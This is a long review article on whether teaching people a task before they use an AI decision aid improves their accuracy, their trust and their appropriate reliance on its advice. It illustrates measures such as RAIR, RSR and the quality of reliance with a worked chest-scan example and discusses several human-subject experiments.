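# Training users on a task before they work with an AI tool: effects on performance, trust and appropriate reliance

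## What task training, trust and appropriate reliance mean

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. For example, software might mark each chest scan as suspicious or clear, and a medical trainee then looks at both the scan and the mark before deciding. If the software is right on four scans out of five and she follows every mark, she will also be right on four out of five. To do better, she has to spot some of the wrong marks.

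Her hospital could prepare her in two ways. An instructor could teach her to read scans, including what a small tumour looks like and which shadows are harmless. This is task training, which is instruction or practice that improves a person's ability to do the task without AI. Or the instructor could teach her how the software works, that it is right 80% of the time, and which tumours it tends to miss, such as those close to the ribs. This is tool training. The main question here is whether task training improves the decisions people make with AI advice. Tool training is the obvious alternative use of the same teaching time.

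A lot of real training combines learning the task with learning about the AI. If a trainee practises on fifty scans with the software's mark on the screen, and someone tells her the correct answer after each, she learns both what tumours look like and when the software gets them wrong. If her decisions then improve, nobody can tell which lesson was responsible. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used very little of this mixed training. They asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake with AI advice, after two practice reviews with feedback. Two reviews won't teach anyone much, and all participants got them, so they don't undermine the comparison between groups. A study that gave fifty such reviews to one group and none to the other would measure the combined effect of learning the task and learning about the AI.

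### Accuracy alone, accuracy with advice

Unaided accuracy is the share of cases a person gets right without AI advice, and assisted accuracy is the share they get right when the advice is available. Complementary performance means that assisted accuracy is higher than both the person's unaided accuracy and the AI's own accuracy. For example, if a trainee gets 60 of 100 scans right alone and 75 with AI advice, her accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. If the AI alone gets 80 right, she would need to get more than 80 right with its advice to reach complementary performance.

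Schemmer and colleagues judge whether people rely on AI appropriately by whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Their participants did not meet this standard, as they were right on about 55% of reviews alone and did not do significantly better with advice. The model was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers deliberately picked equal numbers of its correct and incorrect answers, so the advice was only 50% accurate. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use a lower standard for complementarity, which requires only that the person and the AI together beat the AI alone. The two standards are the same for a novice who is worse than the AI, but an expert who is better than the AI could meet the lower one and still do worse than she would have done alone.

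How much room training has to raise assisted accuracy depends partly on how accurate the AI is. A rise can also mean less than it seems to. Schoeffer and colleagues work out what happens when a person cannot tell right advice from wrong in a task with two possible answers. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and the person follows its advice in a share $A$ of cases, her expected accuracy is

$$A\,p + (1-A)(1-p)$$

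With $p = 0.8$, someone who follows half of the advice is right 50% of the time, and someone who follows nine-tenths of it is right 74% of the time. The second person takes more advice but is no better at judging it. A course that made people more compliant would therefore raise their accuracy, so one has to look at behaviour case by case to know what the course did.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI's advice in a final decision, whereas trust is an attitude. Much of the field still uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues had people rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can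 trust the AI." *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form, and warns that a high or low score alone does not show that a person has good judgement.

People don't always rely on an AI tool as much as they trust it. A trainee may distrust the software but follow it anyway because thirty scans are waiting. She may also trust it in general but overrule it on a scan where she is sure of what she sees. Schoeffer and colleagues list time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence among the other influences on reliance, and conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who compared AI answers with human ones complained of made-up facts and weak mathematics in the AI's answers but still relied on the AI heavily.

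How far apart they come in practice is less settled. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research on automation and found the correlation across people "quite low" on average. Single studies scatter widely around that:

- In a face-matching experiment, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a ten-question score for trust in AI did not correlate with how much people gained from the system's advice, or with anything else the researchers measured.
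- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between trust-type ratings and agreement with the AI, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in agreement.
- In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general-knowledge questions with advice, and their rate of taking it correlated at .58 with trust in the model on that task and at .41 with trust in it generally.

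Part of this spread probably comes from what the questionnaire measures and when. General attitudes to AI seem to predict little, and less than trust in the specific system on the specific task. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the most specific measure, a trust rating after every problem, and finds that the rating tracks what people do with the advice on the next one.

Even a close link would not make trust a measure of good decisions. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. A training study that reports only a change in trust therefore does not show whether participants made better decisions.

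### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

In a task with two possible answers, anyone who follows correct advice or rejects incorrect advice ends up with the correct answer, so under these definitions the rate of appropriate reliance equals assisted accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes this equivalence for its own two-answer task. To measure more than accuracy, Schemmer and colleagues ask each person for an answer before and after showing the advice. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict, and calculate two shares.

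Relative AI reliance (RAIR) looks at the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which she switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{all cases in which she was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) looks at the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which she kept her own right answer}}{\text{all cases in which she was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

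Here are 100 invented scans for the trainee, with the same totals as before (60 right alone, 80 for the software, 75 together).

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Scans | Enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 50 | neither measure |
| right | wrong | right | 4 | RSR |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | RSR |
| wrong | right | right | 21 | RAIR |
| wrong | right | wrong | 9 | RAIR |
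| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | neither measure |

She switched to the software's answer on 21 of the 30 scans where she was wrong and it was right, so her RAIR is 70%. She kept her own answer on 4 of the 10 scans where she was right and the software was wrong, so her RSR is 40%. She usually follows good advice, but she also follows bad advice more than half the time.

The remaining 60 scans are left out because her first answer already matched the software's advice. On 50 of them, both were right. She would presumably have given the same final answer without any advice, so the match is no evidence that she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point that reliance can't be inferred from the outcome when the first answer and the advice coincide. On the other 10 scans, both were wrong. A simple count of overreliance includes these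 because her final answer follows wrong advice, which gives 16 of the 20 wrong marks, or 80%. But the software misled her on only 6 of those, because she would have missed the other 10 anyway.

This matters for task training. If lessons in scan reading let her get those 10 scans right at first look, but she still gave up right answers for wrong marks at the same rate, she would keep her own answer on 8 of the 20 scans instead of 4. The simple count of overreliance would fall from 80% to 60%, while RSR would stay at 40%. The fall would come entirely from her better scan reading, because she would handle bad advice as before.

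RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because a person who never changes an answer scores 100% on RSR and 0% on RAIR, while a person who always follows the AI scores the reverse. Adding the two percentages gives a rough check on whether people can tell good advice from bad. If someone is equally likely to switch to the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong, the sum will be about 100.

Without explanations of the advice, participants in the hotel-review experiment had an RSR of 71.9% and a RAIR of 29.6%. Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two rates add up to 101.5%, which suggests that participants mostly kept their first answer whatever the advice was. (When the software also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the sum rose to 108%.) In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical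 Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists on images of skin lesions. When the doctors were wrong and the advice was right, they switched in 139 of 1,384 cases, a RAIR of 10%. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 86%. They therefore gave way to wrong advice in 14% of cases, slightly more often than they accepted right advice. A separate test in the same study found slightly stronger reliance on correct advice than on wrong advice, and AI support raised the doctors' accuracy by about one percentage point.

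Other common measures capture how much people rely on AI but not whether they should. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. The switch fraction can be a poor measure of the quality of reliance. In the general-knowledge study, participants reversed their answer in 58% of conflicts, but their accuracy only rose from 62.7% to 63.1% because the advice was no better than their own answers.

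Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour and found three competing definitions. Ten studies compared final answers with the advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two asked whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. If the trainee's first mark is wrong and they switch to a right one, this is "appropriate reliance" under the first definition, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. So two studies that both report less overreliance may well have counted different things.

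### Advice first or answer first

RAIR and RSR can be calculated only if users give an answer before they see the AI's advice, and many real systems don't collect one. For example, the AI's mark may already be on the scan when a trainee opens it. Researchers call this the concurrent design. In the sequential design, users answer first and then see the advice.

A concurrent experiment on the 100 scans above would record 71 right marks followed, 9 right marks rejected, 16 wrong marks followed and 4 wrong marks rejected. A very different trainee could produce the same four numbers. Suppose that, working alone, she would be right on 74 scans. On 10 scans only the software is right, and she switches to its answer on 1 of them. On 4 scans only she is right, and she keeps her answer every time. Her RAIR is 10% and her RSR 100%, against 70% and 40% for the first trainee. Neither measure can be calculated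 from the concurrent experiment, because it doesn't record the trainees' answers before they see the software's marks.

The sequential design also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many decisions outside the laboratory involve no independent judgement before people see the AI's advice. They prefer the concurrent design for these reasons, but 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential design and 4 used a concurrent one, with some using both. *Interacting with fallible AI* uses a compromise in which people sort a set of images without advice in one session and the same images with advice in a later one. This provides an unaided answer for each image, although people sometimes change their minds between sessions for reasons unrelated to the AI.

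### What different kinds of study can show about cause

When researchers assign training at random, any later difference between the groups is due to what the training contained or to chance. *Interacting with fallible AI* randomly assigned participants to receive either instructions that encouraged distrust or plain information, so it tests instruction about the tool. A field experiment assigns training or access to AI in a working clinic, firm or school. It can show an effect under real conditions, but the researchers have less control over what else people learn during the study.

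Studies that compare people by their existing skill at a task can show that skill and good use of advice are correlated, but not that teaching the skill would improve the use of advice. In the face-matching experiment, people who did better unaided also gained more from the system's advice, as a share of what they had left to gain. The reason may have been their skill with faces, or they may have been more careful with everything on the screen. Comparisons by profession, such as radiologists against students, are even weaker evidence of cause, because the groups differ in age, responsibility and working habits as well as in knowledge of the task. The same problem arises within a single profession. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more years of practice relied less on the AI, but the study did not assign those years, so other differences between the dermatologists could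 explain the result.

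## How task knowledge could change the use of AI advice

A course in scan reading might help a trainee get more scans right on her own. It might also help her recognise wrong advice, or teach her which scans are hard, so that she relies on the AI tool for those. But it might also make her more confident in her own answers, so she could start to reject good advice as well as bad. One course can have all of these effects at once, and some can work against others.

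### Four routes from training to decisions

The table gives the likely result if a course changed only one of these things. The entries are predictions based on how each change would work, not findings.

| What the course changes | Overreliance | Underreliance | Trust in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | falls, with RSR unchanged | falls, with RAIR unchanged | little change, perhaps a small rise |
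| Recognition of wrong advice | falls, and RSR rises | little change | falls for wrong advice |
| Self-confidence | falls, and RSR rises | rises, and RAIR falls | little change, though she trusts herself more |
| Sense of which scans are hard | falls on easy scans | falls on hard scans | varies more from scan to scan |

Higher unaided accuracy helps the trainee even if she treats the advice exactly as before. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Suppose the trainee does the same, her software is 80% accurate, and her errors are unrelated to the software's. If she gets 60% of scans right alone, she will get about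 68% right with advice. If a course raises her unaided accuracy to 70%, she will get about 75% right with advice, a gain of about seven points. But if she accepted the software's answer in 90% of all disagreements, the same course would raise her accuracy with advice by only one point, because the software's answer would nearly always replace hers. The course would also increase the share of scans on which she and the software initially agree from 56% to 62%, which might raise her trust in it a little.

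In the five studies where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues found that those who did better alone also did better with advice. High and low performers did not differ systematically in how they used the advice. This is consistent with skill helping mainly by improving people's first answers, although the researchers did not experimentally vary skill in these comparisons.

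Recognising wrong advice is the benefit people usually hope for from expertise. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) suggests, for example, that physicians who know a disease well will be better at noticing when a system misdiagnoses it. When there are only two possible answers, knowing that the advice is wrong means knowing the right answer, but this ability differs from unaided accuracy when the user and the software disagree. Suppose a user thinks a scan is clear and the software marks a shadow near the collarbone. Before training, she might assume the mark showed something she had missed, but afterwards she can look at the shadow again, see that two ribs overlap there, and keep her answer.

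A user's self-confidence affects how she responds to all advice that conflicts with her own answer, good or bad. If a study measured only overreliance, extra confidence would look like a success, because she would follow wrong advice less often. The sum of RAIR and RSR helps distinguish extra confidence from better judgement, because confidence alone should barely change it. Extra confidence could do harm, since people in the ten datasets already rejected about two-thirds of the correct advice they disagreed with.

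If a person reading chest scans had a better sense of which ones are hard, she could defer to the software when she is likely to be wrong and keep her own answer when she is likely to be right. She might follow as much advice in total as before. Deferring on hard scans only helps if the software does better on them than she does. If they both struggle with faint tumours behind the heart, she gains little by deferring on those.

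### When rejecting more advice pays

Training may well make people reject more of the AI's advice, both wrong and right. Whether that helps overall depends on how often the AI is right.

Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the rate at which the person accepts right advice, and $w$ the rate at which she accepts wrong advice. In a task with two options, her final answer is right in only two situations. Either the AI is right and she accepts its advice, which happens in a share $a\,c$ of cases, or the AI is wrong and she rejects its advice, which happens in a share $(1-a)(1-w)$. Her assisted accuracy $T$ is the sum:

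$$T = a\,c + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If she accepts right and wrong advice equally often, this reduces to the formula that Schoeffer and colleagues give for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. Unlike RAIR and RSR, $c$ and $w$ cover every case, including those where she would have given the AI's answer without its advice. The trainee with 100 scans followed 71 of the 80 right marks and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so her $c$ was 0.89 and her $w$ was 0.80.

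Now suppose that a course lowers $c$ by $\Delta c$ and $w$ by $\Delta w$. She loses $a\,\Delta c$ in accuracy by rejecting more right advice, and gains $(1-a)\,\Delta w$ by rejecting more wrong advice. These cancel out when

$$\Delta w = \frac{a}{1-a}\,\Delta c$$

With an AI that is 80% accurate, each 1-point drop in $c$ must therefore be offset by a 4-point drop in $w$. With one that is 95% accurate, the drop in $w$ must be 19 points, because so little of the advice is wrong.

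In an invented example, a course lowers a trainee's rate of accepting advice from 0.90 to 0.85 when the advice is right and from 0.70 to 0.45 when it is wrong.

| | Accepts right advice ($c$) | Accepts wrong advice ($w$) | Accuracy with an 80% AI | Accuracy with a 95% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| After the course | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.835 |
| AI alone | – | – | 0.80 | 0.95 |

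The course lowers $w$ by 5 points for every point it lowers $c$. That ratio is just high enough for the course to help her with the 80% AI, but far too low with the 95% AI. The course would help her with any AI less than about 83% accurate and harm her with any AI above that.

The AI alone is more accurate than she is in all four cases. With the 95% AI, even if she rejected every piece of wrong advice after the course, her accuracy would be only about 86%, because she would still reject 15% of the right advice.

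The same arithmetic affects how to interpret experiments. Researchers sometimes show people equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers, as Schemmer and colleagues did, to get enough errors to study. When advice is right half the time, a one-point drop in $w$ is enough to offset a one-point drop in $c$, and this course would raise accuracy from 60% to 70%. If a hospital adopted the course because of that result and used it with software that is 95% accurate, accuracy would fall by 3.5 points.

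### How much people rely and how well

In the example, the course changed both how much advice the trainee accepted and how well she chose which advice to accept. Schoeffer and colleagues call these the quantity and quality of reliance. Quantity is the share of all advice that a person accepts. For any given quantity, there is a best accuracy she could reach, if she rejected as much wrong advice as possible, and a worst accuracy. Their quality score $Q$ gives her position between the two:

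$$Q = \frac{T - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

With the 95% AI, the trainee accepted 89% of the advice before the course. At that rate, her accuracy on the scans could have been anywhere from 84% to 94%. It was 87%, so her $Q$ was 0.30. After the course she accepted 83%, for a possible range of 78% to 88%. Her accuracy was 83.5%, so her $Q$ was 0.55. She was better at choosing which advice to accept, but she accepted so much less of it that her accuracy fell. With the 80% AI, her $Q$ rose from 0.43 to 0.55 and her accuracy rose slightly.

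Schoeffer and colleagues also show that a person can beat an AI with accuracy $a$ only if she accepts more than $2a-1$ of its advice. For an AI that is 95% accurate, that is 90%. The trainee accepted slightly less than this before the course and even less afterwards, so she could not have beaten the AI either time, however well she chose which advice to reject.

The quality score $Q$ does not correct for chance. If the AI is right 95% of the time, someone who accepts half of its advice at random scores 0.5, while someone who accepts 89% at random scores 0.11. A course that only made people reject more advice could therefore raise $Q$ without teaching them anything. In the example, this effect accounts for a small part of the rise in $Q$.

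Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, offers another way to separate the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who have to detect an AI's errors, and Berger and colleagues build on their approach. They calculate two numbers from the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice:

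$$d' = z(\text{right}) - z(\text{wrong}), \qquad \text{bias} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{right}) + z(\text{wrong})\,]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A person with a higher $d'$ is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a person with a higher bias is less ready to accept advice, whether right or wrong. Berger and colleagues use only the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, but the calculation also works on the rates in the invented example, where the trainee's $d'$ rises from 0.76 to 1.16 and her bias from −0.90 to −0.46.

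If the course had improved her judgement of advice without making her warier, she would have accepted about 93% of right advice and 63% of wrong advice. With the 95% accurate AI, her accuracy would have risen from 87% to 90% instead of falling to 83.5%. With the 80% accurate AI, her accuracy would have reached 82%, higher than the AI's own. Her greater wariness therefore accounts for the whole loss in the example.

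Whether task knowledge changes only one of the two is an open question. In an online experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some of them received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations did not change overall accuracy, but people who received them needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. People with more knowledge of the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but they did not set a different threshold for evidence. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as open to this shift as novices. The result doesn't quite establish that, because knowledgeable people could have the same threshold on average and still be moved less by the recommendations. Benk and Miller also measured knowledge instead of teaching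 it, and they tested how well people spotted themes, which is not the same as spotting the AI's errors.

Whether people need to change how much advice they accept or get better at telling good advice from bad varies a lot between tasks. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, which Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people working alone judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly, while the AI judged 87% correctly. They would have gained a great deal simply by accepting more advice. In another of the datasets, people were right 88% of the time about whether book reviews were positive or negative, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Their readiness to accept advice was already about neutral, so any large improvement had to come from telling good advice from bad. A course that sharpened people's judgement would suit the book reviews better than the hotel reviews, where a little more confidence in their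 own judgement could seriously reduce accuracy.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of loss in people's use of AI advice. "Reliance loss" comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and "discrimination loss" comes from following it on the wrong cases. Of the 100 scans, the trainee disagreed with the software on 40 and switched to its answer on 27. With perfect hindsight, she would have switched on exactly the 30 where it was right and ended with 90 right answers. If she had still switched only 27 times, but always on the right scans, she would have ended with 87. She got 75. Of the 15 right answers she missed, 3 were due to switching too rarely and 12 to switching on the wrong scans.

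Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the information available. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from a law school admission test, people followed the AI more often than this ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is typical, a better sense of which cases are hard would help more than any change in how much people rely on the AI overall. The size of the loss is uncertain because the main estimate of the ideal decision-maker's performance uses the experiment's own results and so is probably too high. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. In the hotel-review experiment, even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from having people's answers as well as the AI's. Better use of the advice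 could have brought those people closer to the AI's performance, but they would have needed to know more about the reviews to do much better than the AI.

### Where the simple model fails

The worked example assumes that the trainee accepts advice at the same rates whichever AI she uses, but real people adjust. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a finding by Dunning and colleagues that people tend to rely too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. After a week with the 95% software, the trainee would probably accept more of its advice, both right and wrong, than she would with the 80% software. The fall in accuracy might then be smaller than in the example, or disappear.

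The rates also vary from case to case, so an average over one set of cases is a poor guide to another set with a different mix. If a test contains mostly obvious AI errors, such as a mark on a healthy collarbone, a trained person will reject nearly all of them and her $w$ will be very low. She may do much worse in a clinic where the software's errors are subtle.

Some errors also do more harm than others, whereas $T$ counts every wrong answer the same. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses the standard result that the best threshold for calling something a signal depends on how good or bad each outcome is. It also shows that a person with an alarm system should use two thresholds, requiring less evidence when the alarm has sounded. In the example with the 95% AI, the course would break even if accepting wrong advice were 3.8 times as bad as rejecting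 right advice. But a trainee can miss a tumour either by accepting a wrong "clear" or by rejecting a right "suspicious", and the harm to the patient is the same. A hospital that cares most about missed tumours should therefore work out $c$ and $w$ separately for each kind of mark. The weighted score that Schoeffer and colleagues propose has the same problem, because it penalises accepting wrong advice more than rejecting right advice, whatever happens to the patient.

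Finally, people and AI systems may make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. In these cases, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but disagreed with it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Since they hadn't seen the AI's answer, they could not have been deferring to it and must often have made the same mistake independently.

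Training could make this overlap worse. If the course teaches the same signs of a tumour that the software learned from its training scans, the trainee will improve mostly on scans that the software already gets right. If the trainee whose unassisted accuracy rises from 60% to 70% improved only on those scans, her assisted accuracy would still rise to about 75%, almost exactly as before. But she would keep following 52% of the wrong marks, compared with 44% if she had improved evenly across all scans.

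## Experiments that teach people the task before they receive AI advice

Researchers can test whether learning a task changes how people use AI advice by teaching the task to a random half of their participants and then showing everyone the same advice. But training usually also shows people how well they do the task. A trainee who marks fifty scans and sees the right answer after each one learns what tumours look like, but she also learns that she gets only six in ten right. If she then takes more of the software's advice, it could be because she has seen how often she is wrong, even if she hasn't become better at reading scans.

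### Feedback after every prediction

The simplest way to teach a prediction task is to let people practise and tell them how they did each time. In *Expertise, Personal Experience and Algorithm Aversion*, Gao, Wang and Wang (2021) registered an experiment in which 1,200 people would each make ten predictions. Half, whom the researchers call "experts", would get feedback on their performance immediately. The other half, the "laypeople", would get it after a delay. Both groups would therefore get the same amount of practice, which is a strength of the design. In a related experiment, one of the tasks was to guess celebrities' body mass index from photographs of their faces. With immediate feedback, someone who guesses too high can guess lower for the next similar face.

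Both groups then make new predictions with advice from an AI. The main measure is weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their own prediction toward the AI's. If someone predicts an exam score of 60, the AI predicts 80 and she settles on 65, her weight on advice is 25%.

*Training and AI Aversion*, a seminar abstract that opens with the same two sentences as the registration, reports the outcome. The trained experts were "slightly more acceptive of AI advice" than people with equivalent experience. The abstract gives no effect size and no figures on whether the training made predictions more accurate.

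Better skill alone should have had the opposite effect. Suppose that a person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that neither tends to predict too high or too low. If $\sigma_P$ is the typical size of the person's errors and $\sigma_A$ the typical size of the AI's, the most accurate blend of the two predictions gives the AI's a weight of

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

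If the AI's estimates are typically off by 6 points and a person's by 12, the ideal weight for her to give the AI's advice is 80%. If a course cuts her typical error to 9 points, the ideal weight falls to 69% because her own estimates are more accurate.

Gao and colleagues assume that people give AI advice less weight than they should. In practice, people may start so far below the ideal weight that any increase is an improvement. But if trained people moved closer to the ideal by accepting more advice, their better predictions would not explain the change. Seeing repeated errors may have made them humbler about their own predictions. The laypeople would have learned the same humility if they received their delayed feedback before the AI's advice, but the registration does not specify when they received it.

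For a larger version, Gao, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Expertise, Personal Experience, and Algorithm Aversion (new study 1)*, planned to recruit 1,872 people in eight groups of 234. Half would get advice from a human instead of an AI, to test whether training changes how people treat AI advice specifically or advice in general. The plan also listed the gap between the ideal and actual weight given to advice as a main outcome. This gap would show whether trained people use advice better, but *Training and AI Aversion* includes no result for it.

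Feedback can also turn people away from good advice. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that Arkes, Dawes and Christensen published in 1986. Participants used three grades from each student's report card to judge whether the student had made the honours roll. They also had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Most departed from the rule and scored lower than if they had always followed it. They departed from it more when they got feedback.

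The timing of the feedback might explain why it had the opposite effect to the one in *Training and AI Aversion*. Arkes and colleagues gave people feedback while they were using the rule, so it showed them the rule's errors as well as their own. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, people practised before they saw any advice, so the feedback could show them only their own errors. But the experiments differ in many other ways, including the task and the kind of advice.

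### Finding out which cases are hard

Liang and colleagues ran experiments with an algorithm that was right on 70% of cases, and they told participants this. Some cases were easy for people and others were nearly impossible, but the algorithm was equally accurate on both. The best approach was therefore to ignore the algorithm on the easy cases and follow it on the hard ones.

In the first experiment, 55 psychology students practised on 44 easy mammograms with feedback, then classified a mixture of easy and hard ones. Another 32 students did a similar experiment in which they judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. On the easy cases, students were right about 90% of the time and overruled the algorithm when it was wrong. On the hard cases, its advice raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points for mammograms and 4 points for dots. That brought them to about 60%, but they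 could have reached 70% by always following the advice. Since all the students had practised in the same way, these results don't show whether practice made them selective about following the advice.

Liang and colleagues did vary the training. They randomly assigned 162 students to practise on either 80 easy dot displays or 80 easy ones followed by 80 hard ones. Both groups got feedback after every trial and a score at the end of each block. In the test, students could ask for the algorithm's recommendation by pressing a key and waiting one second.

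The extra practice did not improve the students' skill. They were right on 53% of the hard practice trials, barely above chance, and did about as well in the test as students who had never practised on hard displays. But they asked for the algorithm's recommendation on 40% of hard trials, compared with 30% in the other group. Both groups asked on only 8% of easy trials. The students with extra practice had presumably learned that they could not do the hard trials, so they asked for help on them more often.

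This made little difference to their accuracy. Across the experiment, students were right on 67% of the hard trials where they asked for the recommendation and on 59% of those where they decided alone. At those rates, ten extra requests per hundred hard trials would add about one right answer. If they had always asked for the recommendation and followed it, their accuracy on hard trials would have risen from 61% to about 70%.

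Liang and colleagues also showed half of the students their scores after each block of the test, with separate figures for easy and hard trials. This had no overall effect on how often students asked for help. Among students who had practised only on easy displays, those who saw their scores asked for help on 15% of all trials, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Liang and colleagues tentatively suggest that these students used the scores to track their own improvement and did not compare them with the algorithm's 70%.

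In a final experiment with 65 students, everyone practised on hard displays and saw the algorithm's score beside their own. Half were also told directly that they could get 70% of the hard displays right by using the algorithm. These students asked for advice on 56% of hard trials and the others on 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Both groups asked more often than students in the previous experiment, but Liang and colleagues had also introduced a bonus for getting more than 65% of hard trials right in at least two blocks, so the increase may not have been due to seeing the algorithm's score.

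Requests on hard trials rose over the course of the test, so some students were still learning when to ask. Several others told the researchers that they wanted to compete with the algorithm and thought of its recommendations as a crutch. People who have just worked hard to learn a skill might feel this even more strongly.

### Correcting people who misjudge themselves

People who overrate their ability may reject good advice because they don't think they need it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tried to correct this with a short tutorial. Its 249 online participants answered logic questions, each with a paragraph of text and four possible answers. They chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They did six questions, then four, then another six, and after each set of six they estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on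 four questions in each set of six.

For a random half of the participants, the four questions in the middle were a tutorial. After answering each one, they saw the right answer and, if they had got it wrong, an explanation of why their answer was wrong and the right one was correct. The rest answered the same four questions without feedback.

The fairest test of the tutorial compares the two halves on the last six questions. He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, RAIR or RSR. The difference in RAIR came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.031, but their threshold was 0.0125 because they were testing several hypotheses. The tutorial did not change trust either. Participants' average rating of the AI was 3.00 out of 5 before it and 3.02 after.

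He and colleagues then looked separately at the people in the tutorial group who had overestimated or underestimated their score on the first six questions.

| | Overestimators (50 people), before | After | Underestimators (37 people), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with advice | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| RAIR | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| RSR | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

The underestimators' losses were all statistically significant, but none of the overestimators' gains were. He et al. suggest that the tutorial helped overestimators and harmed underestimators, so the effects cancelled out in the overall comparison. Underestimators may have learned that they were better than they thought and started to feel superior to the AI. They may also have lost trust in it because it was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions.

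Luck could explain much of the same pattern. If everyone had a 57% chance of getting each question right, the average accuracy in the experiment, and guessed that they got three out of six, those who happened to get four or more right would count as underestimators. They would average about 74% on those questions and 57% on the next six, even with no tutorial in between. In the experiment, underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. Because real people differ in ability, luck would cause a smaller fall than in this example, but there would still be one. Luck especially affects RSR because the AI was wrong on only two questions in each set, so each person's figure depends on two answers at most.

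The same problem affects the result that He and colleagues consider their clearest success. Among people who had misjudged their score on the first set, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 after the tutorial. But people selected for misjudging their score will usually misjudge it by less the next time, even without a tutorial. Ruling this out would require a comparison with similar people who didn't take the tutorial, and the before-and-after tests cover only people who did.

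He and colleagues also found that overestimators whose self-assessment came down the most had the largest gains in accuracy, and they calculate that better self-assessment accounts for 59% of the gain. But they measure self-assessment as a person's estimated score minus her actual score. If she guesses four both times and her actual score rises from two to four, her self-assessment improves by two points. Improvements in self-assessment and accuracy would therefore be closely related even if the tutorial had taught people nothing about their own ability.

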